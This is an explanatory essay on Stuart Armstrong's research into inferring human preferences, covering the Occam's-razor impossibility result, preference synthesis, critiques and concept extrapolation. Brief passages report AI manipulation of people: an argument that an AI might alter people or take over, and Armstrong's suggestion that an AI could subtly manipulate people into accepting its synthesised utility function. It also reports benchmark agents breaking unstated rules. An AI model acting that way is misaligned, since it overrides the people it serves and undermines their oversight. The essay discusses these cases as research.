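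A year earlier, Armstrong had been trying to model irrationality in detail. His sketch from September 2016 represents a person by a map from reward functions to policies, then adds particular weaknesses. People revise only some of their beliefs when they learn something new, and often by the wrong amount. They never think of most of the actions open to them, and they can behave like several agents with different goals. With the right map, an AI could work backwards from behaviour to reward. By October 2017, Armstrong had concluded that behaviour can't establish which map is right. He had initially hoped that a preference for simple explanations would settle it, but now thought this failed too.

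### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the argument precise. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy:

p(R) = π

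An observer can see only π, the person's policy. The paper generously assumes that the AI knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The AI can then predict every action and has nothing left to learn from watching, but it must still split π into a planner and a reward function.

Any reward function at all can be half of such a pair. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. Four pairs matter most for the argument, and all of them fit the rocket pilot's behaviour perfectly:

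| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest-scoring action each turn | 1 for whatever the pilot does, 0 for anything else | The pilot wants exactly this flight and flies it perfectly |
| Picks the lowest-scoring action each turn | −1 for whatever the pilot does, 0 for anything else | The pilot hates exactly this flight and always picks the worst action |
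| Ignores the reward and outputs the pilot's policy | 0 for everything | The pilot wants nothing |
| The right planner, reversed | The right reward function, with every sign flipped | The pilot wants to avoid the station but plans so badly that the rocket docks |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs "degenerate". None of them contains any real information about the pilot's biases.

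An AI that can't rule out any reward function has no safe way to act. The paper measures the danger by regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. It uses an existing theorem that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the AI must either dock the rocket or keep it away, and docking is worth either +1 or −1, with the opposite value for keeping away. If it picks one, it could lose the full 2 points, but if it tosses a coin, it expects to lose 1 point whichever reward function is correct.

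### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for the right planner and reward function is a million bits long. A few more instructions can run it, apply the planner to the reward function to get the pilot's policy, and repackage that policy as one of the degenerate pairs. If those instructions take 200 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. It would need far fewer if a much shorter program could produce the policy. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore does little to rule out the degenerate pairs.

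The same reasoning shows that the right pair and its sign-flipped opposite have almost the same complexity. A small difference could still matter, because the usual simplicity rule halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so a gap of ten bits would make the simpler pair 1,024 times as probable. But the proof does not show which pair is simpler, and replacing "maximise" with "minimise" might not lengthen a program at all.

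Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these simple manipulations briefly. (Someone could design a language in which the right pair has a one-character name, but they would have to know the right pair first.) They don't prove that the right pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, with three informal arguments:

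- Human biases are intricate. Irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair has to include details like these.
- Judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Choosing one set of judgements takes information that the behaviour may not contain.
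- People have tried for thousands of years to give a simple account of human rationality, and have failed.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. The paper sketches a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, though the proof needs an extra assumption for two of the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a hybrid that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement. In a note on a republished version of Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considered it suggestive, but not conclusive, about the methods machine learning uses to favour simpler models.

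### Could the simplest explanation still be right?

One critic of the paper pointed out that its informal arguments show that the right pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. Any program that reproduces human behaviour will be long, and the shortest one might run the right planner on the right reward function. If so, each degenerate pair would have to contain the right pair, and a search that began with the shortest programs would find the right pair first.

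The critic also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and this method also allows degenerate explanations, such as a universe that started empty and has a single law listing everything that ever happens. Yet simplicity still seems to lead physicists to sensible theories.

Armstrong replied that the degenerate pairs weren't his main worry, since two bits of information would exclude them. Others almost as bad would remain, and anyone who excluded all of those would effectively have defined the right pair by hand. He had a similar exchange with a commenter who proposed checking each explanation against obvious facts. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and argued that any reward function that gave stabbing a higher reward must be wrong. Armstrong agreed that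 rejecting any particular reward function is easy, but thought that far too many bad ones would remain. The commenter expected a reasonably large set of examples to be enough, and neither persuaded the other. To use the knife test, one must assume that people don't want to stab themselves, and that excellent assumption doesn't come from the behaviour.

Armstrong also rejected the comparison with physics. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could complete the task of predicting the world, but an AI that could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide what the person wants. Two minus signs that cancel out in a physical theory are harmless because they don't change its predictions. The sign-flipped pair doesn't change the predictions either, but an AI that picks it and maximises its reward function will do the opposite of what the person wants.

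Armstrong's best argument for the conjecture is that the right pair determines both a person's behaviour and how far they fall short of their own goals in almost every situation. A program for the right pair must therefore be long enough to generate both the behaviour and the biases. The critic answered that some short calculation might derive the biases from the behaviour. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but nobody had found such a calculation, and he took that as evidence against it. The critic is right that the paper leaves this open, though they also suspected, for other reasons, that simplicity alone would not be enough.

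### Why more flights don't help

IRL has other ambiguities that are less troublesome. Doubling every reward does no harm because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Two different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one environment, but observing the person in other environments can separate them. In Armstrong's emergencies, for example, the pilots switch to the faster route when the penalty for delay reaches 15, which shows that each ±2 carries a penalty of 10.

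That calculation assumes that the pilots choose optimally. If they panic in emergencies and treat every turn of delay as twice as bad as it is, they will switch at 7.5, and the AI will infer a penalty of 5 for each ±2. Calm pilots who minded ±2 and ±3 half as much would make the same choices in every emergency, so the AI could not tell from those choices whether the pilots were panicking or had a weaker dislike of ±2 and ±3. Both explanations are ordinary, unlike the degenerate pairs.

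The apparently overconfident pilot from February 2016 presents the same problem. The pilot may be overconfident and want to dock, or may be fully rational and want exactly this flight, including the scramble near the station. Armstrong's tests use the pilot's reactions as further evidence, but these are also behaviour, so a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the pilot does will fit them too.

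The tests can still work if the AI starts with suitable assumptions. The test for error works only if pilots are competent most of the time. The wording test depends on equivalent descriptions making no difference to what someone really wants, and the playlist test depends on people valuing information that bears on their real preferences. These assumptions are reasonable, but no number of flights could establish them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't by themselves establish what ought to be.

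Goal completion includes some normative assumptions, starting with the stated goal. But "dock fast" isn't enough to identify the pilot's full goal, because the AI could keep it and add an enormous bonus for doing exactly what the pilot did. Armstrong's 2016 algorithm avoids this only because its short list of candidate features doesn't include such a bonus, so the list is also an assumption about what people might care about.

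### Where the assumptions could come from

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions. Armstrong later suggested that evolution gave people similar capacities for empathy, which they use to guess what others want and predict what they will do. These capacities already differ somewhat between cultures, and he expects them to fail in unfamiliar cases, such as people who have radically altered their own minds.

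Programmers can add such assumptions without noticing. In one case Armstrong describes, they build a clickbait detector by collecting examples and adjusting the system until its classifications look right. To decide what looks right, they have to judge which articles people will click on without really wanting to read them. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he expects the system to work poorly in situations where the programmers' intuitions don't apply.

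Another source is the process that produces the behaviour. In an appendix to the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But someone would still have to know what the variables in the code represent, and in a human brain this is much harder. (Armstrong's 2019 agenda takes up the idea of looking inside the person.)

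### What a wrong assumption costs

Schwarzer and colleagues, citing two earlier papers, warn that reward inference can be "highly brittle" when its model of human behaviour is wrong. The pilot's extra acceleration shows how large the errors can be. If it saves one turn, worth 1 point, and the real risk of needing −2 later is 25%, an AI that assumes rationality will conclude that the penalty for a turn using −2 is below 5. If the pilot believes the risk is only 10%, the penalty could be up to 11, and if the pilot believes it is 1%, the penalty could be up to 101. The AI's error can therefore be arbitrarily large, even though it is wrong about only one of the pilot's beliefs.

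Mistakes about rationality can also lead an AI to manipulate people. Suppose an AI can alter someone so that they pursue a new goal perfectly. It is 99% sure that the person's original preferences are still the ones that count, but allows a 1% chance that the new ones do. Leaving the person alone scores 50 out of 100. Altering them scores 49.6 by the original preferences and 100 by the new ones, for an expected score of 0.99 × 49.6 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.1, so the AI will alter them. Armstrong and Mindermann make this argument in general terms, and add that the incentive is stronger if the person wasn't fully rational to begin with, because the AI could then gain just by taking over and pursuing the original preferences more competently.

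### How much extra information an AI needs

Armstrong later put the argument more simply. People's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, so an AI needs another source of information to learn them. This version depends on the same unproved conjecture as the original. If the right pair of biases and preferences turned out to be the simplest explanation of the behaviour, the AI could find it just by favouring simpler explanations.

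He also conceded that the extra information might be easy to provide. An AI that already understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A commenter asked whether even a human reader would extract the right assumptions from that research. People disagree about the rational answer to some of the best-known puzzles in the psychology of choice, which gives some reason to doubt it. Still, language models have made the suggestion much more practical than it was in 2016, because they learn from large amounts of human writing.

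Published tests mostly examine the easier skill of working out what someone wants when they have left part of it unsaid. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks and made one part of the instructions vague or missing at a time. It combined five language models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context, for 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The agents behaved much like the car that gets its passenger to the airport by running red lights. However, the benchmark deliberately included tools that broke the rules, and some of the unstated rules may have been impossible to guess.

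The scenarios from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter are also harder than a random sample of requests, because the researchers kept only those that at least one leading model did badly on and at least one passed completely. They also examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have discovered what it needed to know. Often the agent never looked. For example, it changed a setting without first checking the user's calendar. A model can understand what people usually want and still fail in this way.

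The closest test to goal completion comes from Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*. They generated 500 planning problems in which a robot knows only some of a person's goals. A language model sees the known goals and the plan the person expects the robot to follow, which relies on false beliefs about the starting situation, and must name the hidden goals. The strongest model in the study, Qwen3.5-27B, named all of them and no wrong ones in 15% to 56% of cases, depending on the type of problem.

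Larger models might do better. A program generated the problems, so knowing what people typically want was little help. Other features made the test easier. The model was told exactly what the person falsely believed, and the person's plan was optimal given those beliefs, so the model never had to decide whether an odd step was a mistake or a preference. Letting models ask questions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Gemma-4-26B improved from 18% to 55% on problems about stacking blocks, while Qwen fell from 56% to 52% on its best type of problem. A second language model played the person and often answered by listing the goals.

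## From goal completion to the 2019 agenda for synthesising preferences

### Looking inside the person

In June 2019 Armstrong published version 0.9 of a research agenda that looks in people's mental models for preferences their behaviour can't reveal. Someone planning a trip to the cinema might imagine going with a friend and going without one, and prefer going with the friend. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting that judgement. Armstrong uses the term "partial preference" for this kind of comparison, which varies one thing in a mental model and holds the rest fixed. The agenda aims to collect a person's partial preferences at a given moment and combine them into one utility function, U_H, which scores states of the world and of the person H, including their history.

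This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result because two people could behave identically and still have different mental models. But Armstrong admits that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption that no one has to make. He chose it because the alternatives have known flaws. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he points out that people lie about what they want, and that their choices are a poor guide when they aren't fully rational. People who knowingly lie say one thing and model another, so Armstrong relies on their mental models instead.

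The definition took several attempts. An early version compared two fixed values, so it couldn't express "the more people smile, the better the world is". Armstrong revised it the following month in *Toy model piece #1*.

### Building U_H

An AI that could read activity in someone's brain would still need to know what that activity referred to. Armstrong proposes testing possible meanings by prediction. If a pattern of activity means "rabbit", it should help predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. If a pattern labelled "hunger" appears only during sex, the label is wrong. The AI also has to avoid patterns so contrived that they match the outside world only because they were constructed to. Without detailed brain data, it could use psychology research, or people's own statements when they have no reason to lie.

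People have only a few mental models in mind at any moment, so the AI has to ask questions to fill the gaps. But a question can create a new preference. Armstrong therefore limits the AI to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that stay close to the person's ordinary state of mind. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, but a long story leading up to it might sway the answer. Answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, get less weight, even if the person feels certain.

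The AI then groups similar preferences and generalises them. Not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. Next, it puts the preferences on a common scale. In the version Armstrong describes to the Future of Life Institute, the best possible outcome scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0. Finally, the AI weights each preference by how strongly the person holds it and adds them up. Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself, are more fragile. Armstrong suggests combining these using a smoothed minimum instead of a sum, so that none of them loses too much.

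Meta-preferences can change the weights before the adding. Suppose someone wants to visit their sister but is afraid of flying, and the only options are to fly or stay at home. With two equally weighted outcomes, the better one scores 1 and the worse one −1. The weights here are invented:

| | Fly to see her | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the sister (weight 5) | +5 | −5 |
| Avoiding the flight (weight 6) | −6 | +6 |
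| Total | −1 | +1 |
| Total after a meta-preference cuts the fear's weight to 2 | +3 | −3 |

The meta-preference, "I would rather not be afraid of flying", has a weight of 4, which the AI subtracts from the weight of the fear. U_H then favours the flight. Meta-preferences don't automatically outweigh other preferences, and if this one had a weight below 1, the person would have stayed at home. People may also disown only part of a fear. Armstrong's example is an amusement park ride, which people want to find neither terrifying nor completely bland.

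Each meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it. Otherwise "I want a simple moral system", which is itself a simple preference, could keep increasing its own weight. In the agenda, even whether to use rationality to resolve conflicts depends on the person's meta-preferences, though Armstrong later considered making the use of rationality an explicit step in *Toy model #6*.

The remaining step is to check U_H for disasters. The synthesis offers some protection because it includes strong general preferences such as "don't kill everyone". Armstrong also wants small changes in the method to leave the quality of the outcome roughly the same. Suppose someone is split evenly between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness. A 45–55 split might lead a powerful AI to build a very different future, but if the future from the even split is acceptable, the other should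 be too. So far Armstrong only hopes the method has this property, and he expects to need experiments in toy environments to find out where it goes wrong.

### What carried over from 2016

The agenda's text doesn't mention goal completion, so the table below compares ideas and doesn't trace a documented influence.

| Goal completion, 2016 | Research agenda, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Candidate features that might explain behaviour | Partial preferences inside mental models |
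| Bias caused by a false belief | Removal of preferences that rest on factual errors |
| Prejudice, including known prejudice | Preferences that a meta-preference disowns |
| An estimate of how complex preferences are | Warnings against both overfitting and oversimplifying |
| Questions to check a candidate feature | One-step hypotheticals |

A candidate feature only had to explain what the pilots did, whereas a partial preference has to exist in someone's mental model, or appear there when they answer a short question. The second requirement rules out the absurd reward function that gives 1 for whatever the pilot does, since no pilot thinks that way.

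False beliefs are also easier to handle. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they think the relationship would make them happy and respected. If they are wrong, the AI keeps happiness and respect as preferences and steers them away from the relationship. Similarly, a pilot who hates speeding up to Wagner has a meta-preference against the habit, so the AI doesn't have to guess this from whether the pilot pays to see the playlist.

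U_H keeps any bigotry that the person endorses. Armstrong says that a bigoted or selfish person will have a bigoted or selfish U_H, apart from any preferences that depend on factual mistakes. He suggests removing the wish to harm others at a later stage, when combining different people's utility functions. But he finds it hard to draw the boundary between harmless preferences, such as enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess, and harmful ones, such as wanting to lower someone into boiling acid.

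In both projects, Armstrong worries more about losing a real preference than about keeping a spurious one. A U_H that matched every answer exactly but generalised to nothing would be useless, so he wants some push towards simplicity, but only a weak one. His worry about losing real preferences is also why he distrusts reflective equilibrium, in which people refine their values until they are consistent. He imagines someone who keeps making himself more compassionate until he values rocks as much as humans, and then removes the humans because they damage mountains.

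The 2019 agenda has no counterpart to the stated goal that gave goal completion its name. The designer supplies only assumptions about where to find a person's preferences and how to combine them.

### Objections and replies

Armstrong thought this route had at least a 10% chance of working, and that there was a 95% chance some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large conceptual ones. He added that the organisers of the original Dartmouth AI conference could have said the same about their plan to develop AI over a summer.

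One commenter did point to a conceptual gap. The commenter valued "positive conscious experiences" but had no way to tell which physical systems have them, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend that preference to every possible universe. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet, and said the problem belonged in the step that ties mental symbols to the world. The problem is no easier there, because that step relies on the things that normally accompany a concept, and an unfamiliar kind of mind may have none of the usual signs of consciousness.

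Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he could deal with contradictory, changeable and manipulable preferences relatively easily, but not with missing ones. He gave the example of a people bred to be slaves, who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Most people have never considered such a case, and their intuitions about it conflict. He would therefore avoid futures in which moral categories break down, even if this means giving up some possible benefits.

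Others questioned whether a utility function is the right kind of object. Someone who wants a robot to remain open to correction cares about how it makes decisions, and one commenter argued that translating this into scores for outcomes creates more chances for error. Armstrong defends utility functions on the grounds that they are stable. Someone who keeps trading chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie and maple pie for mousse will eventually notice the circle and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. He also argues that utility functions can represent almost any preferences, including a moral code, by assigning 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any.

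Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, dispute this. Some options are good in such different ways that people neither prefer one nor rank them equally. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country with no political freedom. A utility function has to give each option a number, so it can't represent this gap in people's preferences. They also argue that rationality doesn't require preferences to fit a utility function. The pie trades show that circular preferences lead to losses, but someone with gaps could avoid those losses by never accepting anything worse than what they had already given up. That weakens Armstrong's argument from stability, though a utility function may still be a useful approximation.

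Another objection, from one commenter, was that U_H exists only in the AI's model of a person, and that once the designers have chosen a procedure, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to compare U_H with. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he writes of synthesising U_H instead of learning it. Armstrong (2020), in *Preference synthesis illustrated*, tried something similar on himself by ranking the Star Wars films. The ranking didn't exist until he made it, and it could have come out differently. His meta-preferences included avoiding circular rankings and wanting to show that *Revenge of the Sith* wasn't a bad film, though he failed to show this. A commenter doubted that these were genuine meta-preferences.

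People may also reject any U_H that an AI presents to them. Armstrong expects this reaction almost regardless of what U_H contains, and he has no way to include it in the synthesis, because the preference amounts to "reject whatever the synthesis produces". He suggests involving people in constructing U_H. He also suggests that, if U_H seems safe, the AI might subtly manipulate people towards accepting it. A commenter replied that anyone who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more. Such manipulation fits badly with the rest of the agenda, which limits the AI to short questions so that it doesn't steer people.

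A sympathetic critic thought the plan had too many hand-designed parts. Researchers once designed the features for image recognition by hand, but larger models with more computing power then did better. Armstrong replies in the interview that researchers can check whether an image classifier works, whereas nobody has the correct U_H to compare results with.

The same objection came up under *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, where a commenter compared understanding other minds to recognising cat pictures. Armstrong accepted that similar learning methods might work for both, but said this would still leave the problem of the missing preferences. Language models have since strengthened the commenter's case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that these models often use evaluative words appropriately without anyone having defined the words by hand.

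The critic also distrusted meta-preferences, because people often endorse principles that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. In the flying example, a one-sentence meta-preference about how someone would like to be was enough to reverse the decision.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the aim of aligning AI with preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a ranking leaves those reasons out. Armstrong's partial preferences keep some of this context, but U_H reduces it to a score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI assistant to follow standards for good assistance that the people affected have agreed on, rather than match one person's preferences. Such an assistant could refuse to help a bigot harm someone, whereas an AI that maximised the bigot's U_H might not. But people would still have to agree on the standards, and the assistant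 would have to work out what each user wants.

For that job, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make rational use of limited time and mental effort, which in Armstrong's terms is another normative assumption. A pilot's mistake might then reflect a shortcut in planning rather than a strange desire. They think this approach may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it favours explanations that make sense of people over those that are merely short.

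### A toy robot with contradictory preferences

By October 2019 Armstrong had changed the way he combined preferences. In *Toy model piece #5* he showed that normalising preferences and adding them can give A and B the same utility even when the person prefers A in a direct comparison. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies a replacement method to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins.

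The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the right bin to the floor with a weight of 12, and the floor to the wrong bin with a weight of 12. These weights are inconsistent, because the two smaller ones add up to 24, not 20. The new method finds the scores that come closest to matching all three, giving more influence to stronger preferences. With the floor at 0, the right bin scores 10.46 and the wrong bin −10.46, a difference of about 21. The robot's preferences about eggs are each 3 weaker, and an egg in the right bin scores 8.60.

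The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1. Repeating the calculation gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs, which closes two-thirds of the gap.

The conveyor belt is a harder case for the method. The robot dislikes eggs moving along the belt towards the exit, but it has no preference that compares an egg on the belt with one elsewhere. The method therefore sets the average score of each group to zero, which gives an egg at the start of the belt +2, although the robot never expressed any liking for eggs there. This is an example of the problem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, in which a number replaces a missing comparison. The robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter happens to remove this result, but a person might have no such meta-preference.

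The model starts with the robot's preferences already identified, weighted and tied to the world, so it barely covers the part of the agenda that Armstrong considers most important. One reader added that people use scales inconsistently without realising it, so an AI would need evidence besides their answers to work out the weights.

### Concept extrapolation

Near the end of the post, the robot encounters a purple cube. It could ignore the cube, give partial credit for putting it in the red cube bin, or use one of two spare bins for in-between objects. The robot's existing preferences don't determine which option is right.

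Armstrong made this the centre of his later work at the company Aligned AI. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he uses "model splintering" to mean that the concepts behind a goal break down in a new situation, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending them to that situation. Value extrapolation does this for the concepts that people's values depend on. His OECD profile credits him with originating value extrapolation as an approach to AI alignment.

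The company's benchmark uses pictures of faces. In the labelled examples, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad", so a classifier could learn either the expression or the text. The AI then sees unlabelled pictures in which the expression and the text don't match, and has to produce separate candidate meanings for the labels. Armstrong says his team managed this with fairly standard training methods. CoinRun, a simple platform game, has a similar ambiguity. The coin is always at the far right during training, so agents learn to run right, and they ignore the coin when it is later placed somewhere else.

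This returns to the missing-feature problem from 2016 and adds a new way to narrow down the candidate features. Armstrong's example is a picture of one handwritten zero above another, labelled "zero". Any curve of either digit could be the feature that matters. Once the AI sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it has reason to treat the top and bottom digits as the two main candidates.

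Unlabelled data can show the AI that it faces a choice, but not which option people want. In the first rocket model, such data could show that the dice can fall off without the passenger being harmed, but not that only one of them matters.

Armstrong's provisional answer is to satisfy several candidates, with diminishing returns to each, for example by adding their logarithms. An AI unsure whether people value art or human lives more would then avoid a world that lacked either one. This fails when the candidates are exact opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines someone who wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong would ignore this possibility unless something in the person's behaviour or preferences suggested it. That is sensible, but it again relies on a human judging that blockchain length is irrelevant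 to what people want from their money.

He has a similar hope for an AI trained on videos of happy people. "Make more videos like these" will always fit the training data best, but he strongly believes that "make people happy" would be among the next-best explanations for an AI with a good model of the world. If so, designers could rule out the goal of making videos and point to human happiness without defining it in detail. He says in the interview that he has not proved this.
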